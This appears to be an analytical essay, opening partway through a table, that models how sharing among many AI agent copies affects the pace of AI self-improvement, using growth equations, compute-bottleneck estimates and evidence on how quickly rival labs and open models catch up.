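| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | about 55% (independent) |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | about 21% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | about 56% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralised) |
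| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

Averaged over all the tests and kinds of team, the relative change from using a team was −0.3%, but results varied enormously. The financial tasks divided naturally, so one agent could read the news about a merger while another went through official filings and a third assessed the effect on the business. The Minecraft tasks were harder to divide usefully. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted it. A centralised team had one agent look up the recipe, another check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third do the crafting.

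Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents used much of their token budget communicating. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. With an average budget of 4,800 tokens, a single agent could use about 670 tokens per turn and a hybrid team only about 110. In the curve they fitted, doubling the number of agents multiplies the number of turns by about 3.3.

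That curve is a poor guide to what thousands of copies would do. The largest teams had nine agents, and a project that runs thousands would use a different structure. Each team also had a budget of only about 3,600 words. If three agents use 1,000 tokens to agree on a plan, that is a fifth of the budget, but it would be a negligible share of a job that takes millions of tokens. The results for software repair and command-line work are especially uncertain, because each combination of model and team attempted only 20 tasks.

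Kim and colleagues found that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent can solve about 45% of the tasks, because there is less left to gain. The office tasks are an exception, and the evidence for an exact threshold weakens once the analysis accounts for having only six tests. If the pattern holds, teams will help better models less on today's tasks, but a research project would presumably move its copies on to harder ones.

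Other work also suggests that the best team size can be small. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports experiments in which teams of agents built web applications. Its title refers to a 1975 book by Frederick Brooks, a software manager who argued that adding people to a late project makes it later. In the experiments, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams. The team that uses the fewest tokens per agent isn't necessarily the fastest or the one that produces the best result, however, so a larger team might still be worthwhile when a project is urgent. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) recommends comparing what one more agent would add with what it would cost.

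Much larger groups can communicate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files during a security test. This suggests that copies can pool findings without anyone telling them to.

### When a mistake enters the common memory

When copies can share findings more easily, false findings also spread faster. The 2023 survey *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* warned that invented facts and misunderstandings could distort information as it spread among agents.

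Suppose that a project's copies are looking for better training data. One copy leaves out very short documents, gets a model that scores 2% higher, and records the finding in the common memory. The gain came only from a lucky random starting point. By the next morning, 200 copies have read the note and left short documents out of their own experiments, which takes each of them five hours, or 1,000 hours in all. Thirty of them then recommend the same filter in notes about other findings. A copy that searches the memory a week later finds 31 notes in favour of the filter, all based on one lucky run. Even if someone disproves the original note and deletes it, the other 30 remain. To find and correct those as well, the project needs a record of which notes depend on which others.

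Repeating the first experiment might have taken ten hours. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many copies will use the result. Suppose that 2% of notes are false, that the check catches every false one, and that each copy using a false note loses five hours. If 200 copies would use a note, leaving it unchecked wastes 20 hours on average, so a ten-hour check saves ten hours overall. If only 20 copies would use it, the average loss is two hours, and the check takes eight hours more than it saves. A larger project therefore has more reason to check its findings before sharing them, and it can spread the checking time over more copies.

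Kim and colleagues found that checking has both benefits and drawbacks. They estimated the extra work caused by errors spreading through a team. Compared with a single agent, it was 17.2 times as much in independent teams, where nothing was checked, 7.8 times in teams that debated and 4.4 times in centralised teams. Independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often as single agents (63.0% of tasks compared with 53.4%), so the 17.2 figure isn't a ratio of wrong answers.

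Kim and colleagues sorted the errors into four types: contradictions, accumulated calculation mistakes, omissions of things the agents had already established, and coordination failures, such as misread messages. Central checking worked best on omissions, reducing them from between 15.8% and 25.2% for single agents to 8.3%, and it reduced contradictions from between 12.3% and 18.7% to 9.1%. Coordination failures affected 1.8% of the work in centralised teams and 12.4% in the more complicated hybrid teams. Centralised teams still took almost four times as many turns as single agents and succeeded about as often overall (46.3% compared with 46.6%).

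Running many copies also produces more results that look good only by chance and need checking. Suppose the copies test 1,000 ideas, of which 20 work. If 80% of the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones pass, the copies record 16 real successes and 49 false ones, so three quarters of the successes in their shared memory are false. Testing those 65 ideas again adds only 6.5% to the number of runs and leaves about 13 real successes and two or three false ones.

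Repeating an experiment reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct a fault in the test. If all the copies grade their models with the same faulty program, every run will give the same wrong answer, and because the copies are the same model, they may all overlook the fault. A project can guard against this with a second grading program, another company's model or a human reviewer, each of which costs more than another run. Some findings hold for small models but not for large ones, and it may take a large training run to find this out.

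## How much sharing speeds up self-improvement

Internal sharing leaves a project with some net gain in useful work after subtracting the work that coordination and checking require. The growth model below illustrates how that gain affects the pace of self-improvement. Its numbers are invented, but it has the same form as the models economists use for AI research.

### A simple growth model

Let A be the efficiency of a project's AI software. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many equally able copies. C is the computing power that the project gives to those copies, so C × A measures how much research labour it has. Sharing multiplies the useful part of that labour by a factor s. For example, the shared notebook at Ash raised each copy's useful hours from sixty to ninety, which makes s = 1.5. The growth rate of A is then:

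growth rate of A = k × (s × C × A)^λ × A^(−β)

Here k is a constant, λ is the parallel exponent, and β measures how fast improvements get harder to find as the software gets better. At β = 0.5, the same research effort produces a tenth of the original growth rate once the software is a hundred times as efficient. In Jones's formula for new ideas, β is 1 − φ.

The formula already counts the benefit of duplicating the weights in C × A. The factor s covers only what the copies pass on to one another after that. Collecting the powers of A gives:

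growth rate of A = k × (s × C)^λ × A^(λ − β)

If s and C stay constant, growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β, meaning that each improvement adds more to the project's research capacity than the rising difficulty takes away. If λ is smaller than β, the software keeps improving, but at a falling rate. A constant s doesn't appear in the exponent of A, so it can't turn slowing growth into accelerating growth.

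A constant s multiplies the growth rate by s^λ. For Ash, progress is 33% faster at λ = 0.7 and 18% faster at λ = 0.4, compared with 50% faster without diminishing returns. For sharing alone to make progress ten times as fast, s would have to be about 27 at λ = 0.7, 100 at λ = 0.5 and 2,150 at λ = 0.3.

Such values would be hard to reach just by avoiding repeated work. Ash's copies were losing 40 of every 100 hours, so even a perfect notebook could raise s only to 100/60, or 1.67. For s to reach 27, the copies would have to waste more than 96% of their time when they don't share. This isn't a strict limit, because sharing can also make the remaining hours more productive by giving every copy better tools. But the largest gain Weng and colleagues measured, 66% more improvement with sharing, is far below a factor of ten.

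### Sharing that changes the trend

Sharing can change the trend if it raises λ. If the share of hours that copies lose to repeated work grows with the size of the group, a method that prevents this growth, such as a list of the approaches that other copies are trying, raises λ. If copies instead lose 40% of their hours to repeated work whether there are ten of them or ten thousand, ending the repetition raises s but not λ.

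Sharing can also change whether growth speeds up or slows down, if copies get better at sharing as the software improves. More capable copies may write clearer notes, search them better and notice more often that two findings are related. If s grows as A^q, the exponent of A in the growth rate becomes λ(1 + q) − β. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.6, growth slows down if sharing doesn't improve, but accelerates if q is greater than 0.2. When q is 0.2, s doubles each time A rises 32-fold.

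The table compares these effects for a project with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.6 that, without sharing, would take 12 months to double A for the first time. In the last row, the project starts with 10,000 copies' worth of labour, and a single copy working alone achieves as much as before.

| Kind of sharing | First doubling of A | Second | Tenth | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | 12.9 months | 22.4 months | 13.9 years |
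| Constant, s = 1.5 | 9.8 months | 10.5 months | 18.3 months | 11.4 years |
| Improves as A grows, q = 0.4 | 11.2 months | 10.4 months | 6.0 months | 7.0 years |
| Raises λ to 0.7 | 1.8 months | 1.7 months | 1.0 months | 1.1 years |

Constant sharing saves time on every doubling, but each doubling still takes 7% longer than the last. Raising λ has by far the largest effect because it applies to the whole group. For example, 10,000^0.7 is 6.3 times 10,000^0.5. So for a large project, the main question about sharing is how much it reduces duplication. That 0.2 increase in λ would be very large, and no experiment has shown that sharing can achieve it among thousands of copies.

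If sharing only saves repeated work, its benefit also has a limit. If the copies lose 40% of their hours to repeated work, s stops rising at 1.67. With q = 0.4, s reaches that limit before A has quadrupled, and growth then starts to slow again. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls such temporary accelerations "growth spurts". It gives the example of the basic programs that run on AI chips. If these already run at half the maximum possible efficiency, research can at most double their efficiency.

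Sharing might get harder as AI improves. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) points out that today's models understand the Transformer, the design behind most language models, because they have trained on millions of posts, tutorials and programs that use it. If copies invented a replacement, no such material would exist for it, and a few AI-written papers would not be enough. The project would have to produce a large and varied set of examples before other copies could use the new design equally well. In the growth model, s would fall when the copies made their most important discoveries.

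Forethought expects this to slow self-improvement without preventing it from accelerating. Even if every step takes 50% longer, each can still be shorter than the one before. This argument holds if the handicap stays the same size, and it applies equally to a constant advantage. A constant s shortens every step, but it can't make each step shorter than the one before.

### Estimates of λ/β

Researchers usually estimate the ratio λ/β, which they often call r, because they can do so without measuring λ and β separately. When the software improves at a steady rate, Jones's model gives:

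λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of research effort

Cunningham and colleagues assume that A has tripled every year, meaning that training a model of a given ability takes a third as much computing as it did the year before. They assume that research effort, which combines researchers and computing, has also tripled every year. The ratio of the two growth rates is therefore 1, which is the border between slowing and accelerating growth.

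The result depends heavily on the estimate of software progress. Other cited estimates range from 1.5 times a year, for training small models, to ten times a year, for the whole process of building a model. If research effort tripled every year in each case, λ/β would range from 0.4 to 2.1. Because these estimates cover different parts of the work, the true value may not lie near the middle of that range.

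Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, reached a similarly uncertain result. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they estimate the ratio separately for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the range extends below it. They say the data on research inputs and outputs are very imperfect, so it is hard to know how seriously to take even this range.

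Eth and Davidson (2025) are more willing to draw a conclusion, arguing in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the evidence suggests feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI has automated AI research. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* then uses the ratio to simulate how fast progress might become. A reader objected in a comment on LessWrong that the paper's estimate of λ, the returns to parallel labour, had no apparent justification, and that readers might mistake formal presentation for evidence. This is a serious problem for any attempt to add sharing to the model, because the effect of sharing depends directly on λ.

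Past data may also make the ratio look too high, because some software improvements work much better in large training runs than in small ones, and researchers had more computing power for training every year. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms raise ability only up to a limit set by the computing power used for training, and then have no effect until the project has more chips. Forethought suggests that software might have improved only half as fast if computing power for training had stayed constant. That would halve λ/β, so an estimate of 1.4 would become 0.7, and growth would slow down instead of accelerating. Forethought agrees that this could very plausibly prevent a software-driven acceleration.

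### Whether computing for experiments limits the gain

So far, the model has assumed that more labour always helps, but Ash had chips for only twenty large trial runs a month. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. They combine the two like this:

research effort = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

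K is the computing available for research experiments, L is the research labour of people and AI copies, and γ sets the weight given to computing. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can replace computing. If σ is close to zero, research needs labour and computing in nearly fixed proportions, so extra labour adds little without extra computing.

The table shows how much research effort increases when useful labour increases but computing for experiments stays the same. Labour and computing have equal weight (γ = 0.5). In the special case σ = 1, research effort is K^γ × L^(1−γ), where K is computing and L is labour.

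| Useful labour multiplied by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10.0 | 30.3 |

At σ = 0.5, even perfect sharing between copies cannot double research effort, so with λ = 0.7 the pace of improvement could rise by at most 62%. But a modest gain in labour speeds up research almost as much at σ = 0.5 as at σ = 2. The dispute about experiments therefore matters much more for claims that sharing will make progress ten times as fast than for claims that it will save a laboratory some time.

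The value of σ also affects whether growth can accelerate. When σ is greater than 1, λ still has to exceed β. When σ equals 1, (1 − γ) × λ has to exceed β, so if labour and computing have equal weight, λ has to be more than twice β. When σ is less than 1, growth accelerates only if β is negative, meaning that improvements get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because even a fixed number of human researchers would then make faster and faster progress.

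The estimate of σ uses data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Wages rose a lot relative to the price of computing over this period, and σ measures how strongly the companies responded by using more computing per employee. The estimate was 2.58, which suggests that labour can easily replace computing.

But a researcher may need experiments close in size to the company's best model, and these need more computing as the best model grows. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw computing, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

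Neither estimate is strong. They rest on 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of experiments near the size of the best model never changed, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. The first estimate also fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently.

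Eth and Davidson answer the compute objection by pointing out that better algorithms have reduced the compute that experiments need. If this continues, a project could run more experiments on the same chips. However, better algorithms also make the largest training runs more efficient. If the project uses that gain to train a more capable model with the same amount of compute, an experiment as large as that training run still takes as many chips as before.

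The disagreement is therefore about how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. If researchers can trust experiments at a thousandth of full size, they can run a thousand of them with the computing power needed for one at full size. Whitfill and Wu show that this doesn't change the outcome if the ratio stays at a thousand. But if AI copies learn to predict full-size results from ever smaller experiments, the number of useful experiments can keep growing without more chips.

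Internal sharing can also reduce duplicated experiments. Suppose that 30% of a laboratory's experiments repeat something that another copy has already tested. A shared log that prevents these repeats could raise the number of useful experiments by 43%. At σ = 0.5, a 43% gain in both labour and experiments raises research effort by 43%, while the same gain in labour alone raises it by only 18%. When chips are scarce, a reliable log of results may therefore be more valuable than a library of tools that saves the copies' time.

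People can be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as many tasks that all need doing, some of which only people can do. Better AI helps by doing more research per chip and by taking over tasks that people had to do. Sharing notes and tools mainly helps in the first way, which matters less as the remaining human tasks become the main source of delay. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a June 2026 report in which Anthropic said human code review had become the new bottleneck. If sharing let copies there write twice as much code, much of it might just wait longer for a reviewer.

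### Patel's case for pooled learning

Dwarkesh Patel (2025) makes a case for sharing that doesn't depend on better algorithms. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, he argues that the main weakness of today's models is that they can't learn on the job. He compares using them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written advice to the next, so that no student would learn to play, however good the advice became.

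Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel about the lack of continual learning. But Patel thinks solving this would have enormous effects, because copies of one AI could work in every part of the economy and combine what they learned, in effect learning every job at once. He says the AI might "functionally become a superintelligence quite rapidly", even if nobody discovered better algorithms after that.

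In the growth model, A measures how efficiently the software uses computing, but Patel's system becomes more capable because it knows more. The system could therefore become superhuman across a wide range of jobs even if λ were smaller than β and algorithmic progress kept slowing down. The growth model thus doesn't refute Patel's argument about how capable the system would become.

The claim is weaker when applied to self-improvement, because lessons from other jobs would speed up AI research only if they were useful for it. Some would be, such as a better way to find faults in large programs. But knowing how a law firm likes its contracts would do little to improve a training run.

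The other jobs could still help by earning money for chips. C would then grow along with A, which has the same effect in the model as improving sharing. If C grew as A^0.4, growth in the earlier example would accelerate, since 0.5 × 1.4 is more than 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues include this kind of feedback and point out that it can work through a single company's revenue, without a large change in the wider economy. This feedback would probably be slower than improving software, because a company first has to win customers and obtain chips and electricity.

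Patel himself expects diminishing returns from adding copies. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he writes that the first thousand copies working as consultants would each learn a lot, and the next thousand would learn less. He doubts that the millionth would see anything very important that the others had missed, and suggests that the benefit might follow a power law in the number of copies. If the exponent were 0.3, a million copies would learn about eight times as much as a thousand.

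The best argument for a larger effect may be one in a reader's reply under the essay. Even if a model needs far more experience than a person to learn a skill, many copies can collect that experience quickly. If it needs 1,000 times as much, 10,000 copies could together collect a thousand years of experience in a tenth of a year, so they would learn in about five weeks what takes a person a year. Pooling would then make up for each copy's slow learning, and the project wouldn't have to wait for someone to invent a method that learns from fewer examples.

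According to the same reply, this works only for skills that many copies can practise at once. The copies couldn't learn to win a war by fighting a thousand different wars. Parts of AI research have the same problem to a lesser degree. Ten thousand copies can practise debugging at once, but no project has enough chips for each of them to do its own full-sized training run. Pooled practice should therefore improve programming and small experiments much sooner than judgement about what will work at the largest scale.

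### What the evidence from 2026 adds

People still do much of the work in AI research, so doubling A doesn't yet double a laboratory's research labour. Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close the feedback is to sustaining an acceleration by itself. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and multiplied three quantities:

strength of feedback = (λ/β) × (gain in research effort per gain in ability) × (gain in ability per gain in A)

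Progress accelerates without any growth in other inputs if the product is greater than 1. With λ/β at 1 and their estimate of 6.5 for the last quantity, each extra point on the index has to make research at least 15% more productive for that to happen. Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by at least 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues then compared this with a survey of Anthropic's staff. The survey was for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic described in April 2026, and staff said that using Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that AI gave almost no benefit in February 2025 and that the index had risen by 16 points since. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which makes the strength of the feedback about 0.6. They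 think the staff probably overestimated the benefit.

A 15% gain per index point would have multiplied productivity by about nine over the same period. To close the gap, better sharing would have had to multiply research effort by a further 2.3. That boost would also have to keep growing at the same rate with every later rise in the index, so installing a better shared memory once would not be enough.

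The conclusion that feedback is too weak is less secure than it looks from the gap between the observed gain of 9% and the threshold of 15%. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the observed gain. But OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, which would lower λ/β and raise the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the benefit per point to keep increasing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

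Other figures suggest that AI has increased activity more than results. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In METR's survey of technical workers, respondents estimated their own productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026.

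Anthropic also reported in September that it had roughly 30,000 agents running at once. Anthropic's own models rated Claude as having "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervised that work. Yet the company found no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI. Limits imposed by experiments or human review could explain this, but so could agents doing mostly useful work of modest importance.

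None of these figures isolates the effect of internal sharing. The agents may have shared code, notes and results, but nobody has published a comparison with an equally large group that didn't. The pace of progress can't show how much sharing helps either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that progress can be rapid without self-amplifying feedback, and that such feedback can begin before progress visibly accelerates. The paper suggests measuring, among other things, how effectively improvements carry over into the next system.

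Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, and note that AI labour would make this cheaper. A company with tens of thousands of agents could adapt this experiment to test sharing. It could set up groups of 100 and 1,000 copies, give each copy the same amount of computing, and let only half the groups of each size share notes and results. After a month, it could compare how far each group had cut the cost of training a small model to a fixed standard. If sharing made groups of both sizes 1.3 times as productive, sharing would have raised s. If the gain were 1.3 times for groups of 100 and 2.1 times for groups of 1,000, sharing would have raised λ by about 0.2.

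## Whether rivals keep up

Rival projects also run copies and can share what those copies learn in the same ways. The relative gaps between projects stay the same only if sharing multiplies everyone's output by the same factor. Suppose that Ash runs ten times as many copies as Birch. At λ = 0.5, Ash produces about 3.2 times as much research as Birch. If both laboratories then start keeping a list of work in progress, which raises λ to 0.7 for both, Ash produces about five times as much. Ash gains more because its copies were duplicating more of one another's work. Methods that reduce duplication therefore favour the largest project, even when every project uses them.

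### Why one project might gain more than another

One laboratory may find a good way of sharing before the others do, but its lead grows only if progress is speeding up. In the growth model's earlier example without sharing, the first doubling of software efficiency takes 12 months and the tenth takes 22. A rival that follows the same path four months later trails by a factor of about 1.26 during the first doubling and 1.13 during the tenth. If sharing improves along with the software, the doublings shorten from 11 months to six, and the gap for a rival four months behind grows from a factor of 1.28 to 1.59.

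A project with more chips can run more copies. This advantage can grow because better models earn more money, which buys more chips. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) adds that a leader might buy up most of the world's AI chips, either because its demonstrations attract more investors or because its software gets more out of each chip. But new chip factories and power stations take years to build, and extra copies bring diminishing returns.

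A project with more users has more to learn from, and a product that learns from its users may attract more of them. But as with Patel's pooled learning, each new group of users adds less than the last, and much of what the project learns from them is of little use for AI research.

Secrecy stops rivals from using a project's improvements, and it gets easier as copies take over the research, since fewer people then know what could be leaked. But a company that keeps its best model to itself can't sell it or learn from its users, so secrecy reduces the company's advantages in money and data. Hanson argued that if other projects shut out a secretive one in return, it would also have to make up for everything they share with each other.

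### When invention speeds up and imitation doesn't

A delay of a few months matters much more when progress is fast. If software efficiency triples every year at today's pace, the gap between a leader and a rival that follows the same path is:

gap = 3^(v × t)

Here v is the pace of software improvement as a multiple of today's, and t is the rival's delay in years. The table gives the leader's efficiency as a multiple of the rival's.

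| Rival's delay | Today's pace | Three times as fast | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.44 | 3.0 | 39 |
| 2 months | 1.20 | 1.7 | 6.2 |
| 12 days | 1.04 | 1.1 | 1.44 |

At today's pace, a rival four months behind trails by a factor of 1.44. If progress becomes ten times as fast and the delay stays at four months, the factor is 39. With the same number of chips, the leader could then run 39 times as many equally able copies, which at λ = 0.5 would produce about six times as much research. But if the delay also shrinks tenfold, to 12 days, the factor is 1.44 again. Whether rivals keep up therefore depends on whether they copy advances faster as progress speeds up.

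In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that leaks and spying mostly wouldn't speed up with AI progress, because they depend on people and institutions that would go on working at their usual speed. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build its first bomb. If AI made progress ten to a hundred times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, he reasoned, a lead of four months to three years would be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then. He gave at least a 30% chance that a single project could gain a decisive advantage in such a world.

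Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had made a mistake in this argument by confusing a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If Ash has 50 secret ideas that Birch lacks, and the field publishes 100 ideas a year, Ash is half a year ahead. If the field then publishes 1,000 ideas a year, those 50 ideas put Ash only 18 days ahead, and it would need 500 to stay half a year ahead.

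If every project keeps all its ideas to itself, the lead in time doesn't shrink. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. In this case, a four-month delay turns into a factor of 39. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public sources instead, the delay becomes much shorter, as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally.

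So the delay depends largely on how much of the leader's progress happens inside the project. Internal sharing could raise that proportion, because much of what the copies learn would stay in the project's own notes and weights. Even after his correction, Kokotajlo thought that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give a company a decisive advantage. He gave no calculation for that figure.

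Rivals' ability to copy also depends on what AI they have. Kokotajlo debated this with Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's essay, in the LessWrong comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*. Kokotajlo argued that engineers would need about as long as they do now to reverse-engineer a new product, even if the country that designed it were progressing a hundred times as fast. Davidson replied that copying starts with more clues than inventing, so AI should speed it up at least as much. It turned out that Kokotajlo was thinking of rivals with human engineers, while Davidson was thinking of rivals whose engineers had AI almost as good as the leader's.

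Davidson accepted that a rival could fall too far behind to copy anything in time. He estimated that if progress were as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario, a six-month lead would be equivalent to about a millionfold increase in effective computing power. He compared this to having a thousand times as many researchers, who also think four times as fast and much more cleverly. But he pointed out that rivals might rent the leader's AI. If several American companies compete to sell access to their models, a German manufacturer could use one company's model to copy another company's products. A company without competitors could refuse to allow this.

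Training time may also limit how fast a rival can copy. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that even a company that instantly understood a rival's new model would have to train its own, which might take three months. If training still took three months when software was improving ten times as fast, the follower would trail by a factor of about 16. But the leader also has to train new models before its copies can benefit from better training methods. If that takes three months as well, the leader can hardly improve ten times as fast. If better software shortens training, the follower can train faster too once it has copied that software.

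### How far behind rivals are now

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, provide a rough measure of how quickly knowledge spreads. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* compares them with the best closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. The table combines its estimates for overall ability, for Chinese and American models, and for particular skills.

| Comparison | Period | Gap |
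|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, overall ability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Open and closed models, overall ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Open and closed models, cyber skills | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Open and closed models, reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Chinese and American models, overall ability | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |

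The four-month figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed one is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model has to score higher, the gap is six months. Some open models also do better on public tests than on private ones, perhaps because their developers focus on the public ones. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two.

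Other evidence makes open models look more competitive. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say that nobody used the open model DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025. They judge that by August 2026 the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming tasks that had made Anthropic's models so profitable.

These gaps allow a crude test of whether imitation speeds up when invention does. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. If imitation had sped up equally, the gap should have roughly halved. Instead, the average gap was three months up to October 2025 and four months in early 2026. But the first average covers time both before and after the acceleration, so it could hide a fall followed by a rise.

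Individual breakthroughs suggest the opposite. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. After OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, a capable open one appeared within four months, although it had not fully caught up. Reasoning may have been easier to copy. Together, these results don't show that imitation reliably keeps up with invention, and they come from a period when the speed of progress only doubled.

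The leading companies are closer to one another. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days from March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead, and the median one held it for about seven weeks. These figures understate how long a company can stay in front, because its new model can overtake its old one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until OpenAI released o1, which led for another 98, so the company was ahead for 194 days in a row. Epoch also counts a new leader even when the difference in scores is too small to be statistically significant. Still, no company's lead on this index looks close to permanent.

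Most estimates of the gap measure how long ago the leader had the ability that the follower has now, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* They don't measure how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present ability. If Birch is where Ash was four months ago but progresses half as fast as Ash did, it needs eight months to reach Ash's present position. This catch-up time is more useful for judging whether a lead will last, but nobody can measure it in advance.

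### How improvements spread between projects

Publication can help rivals even when it leaves out the method. Forethought says that when OpenAI announced o1, a graph showing how performance improved with more computing per question made similar systems much easier to build. Epoch AI says that a small academic team with limited public information nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Knowing that something is possible can also persuade other laboratories to put more effort into it.

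Companies can publish less, and some have. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in a July 2024 essay, but by early 2026 the company was backing away from them. It reportedly still planned to offer open versions eventually. Alibaba also showed signs of releasing fewer open models, while Baidu became more open after the success of DeepSeek-R1. How much rivals can learn from public releases therefore depends partly on business decisions that can change within months.

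Researchers who change jobs take ideas with them, but not always to the laboratories that are behind. Some have left OpenAI for the smaller French company Mistral, while many others have moved from universities to companies with far more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. As copies of an AI system do more of the research, staff moves will probably spread less of it, because departing employees can explain a training method but can't take with them a skill that exists only in a model's weights.

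A rival can acquire some of those skills by training on the model's answers. This takes surprisingly little text. Epoch AI says that developers can transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's ability with about four billion tokens, and that the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. Epoch AI concludes from patchy evidence that the method might let a company reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computing. If the method cut the computing needed by a factor of four, a rival with 10% of the leader's chips could do as much as a rival with 40% could without it.

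Distillation, which trains a student model on another model's outputs, transfers less ability when the student is much smaller. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion weights for each token and scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition. A student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Rivals also can't query a model that its owner keeps private, so distillation helps them least when that model is furthest ahead of the ones they can query.

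Companies try to stop this kind of copying. Google complained that someone had prompted its Gemini model more than 100,000 times to learn how it worked, Fast Company Middle East reported in 2026. That attempt alone was probably too small to transfer a wide range of skills, because collecting four billion tokens would have taken about 40,000 tokens from each prompt. The same report quotes Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, who thinks closed models' advantage over open ones is shrinking.

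A rival that stole the model's weights would get everything the system had learned at once. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a condensed version of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series, warns that American work on AI safety would be mostly irrelevant if others stole the weights of a highly capable model. But a thief would still need chips to run the copies. With a tenth of the owner's chips and λ = 0.5, the thief's copies would produce about a third as much research, and the thief would start to fall behind again unless it also stole the next model.

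Chips are harder to copy than software, and a few companies have most of the chips used for frontier AI. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Epoch AI concludes that computing power is the most important factor in competition at the frontier, and that copying and better algorithms probably can't make up for having a tenth as much of it.

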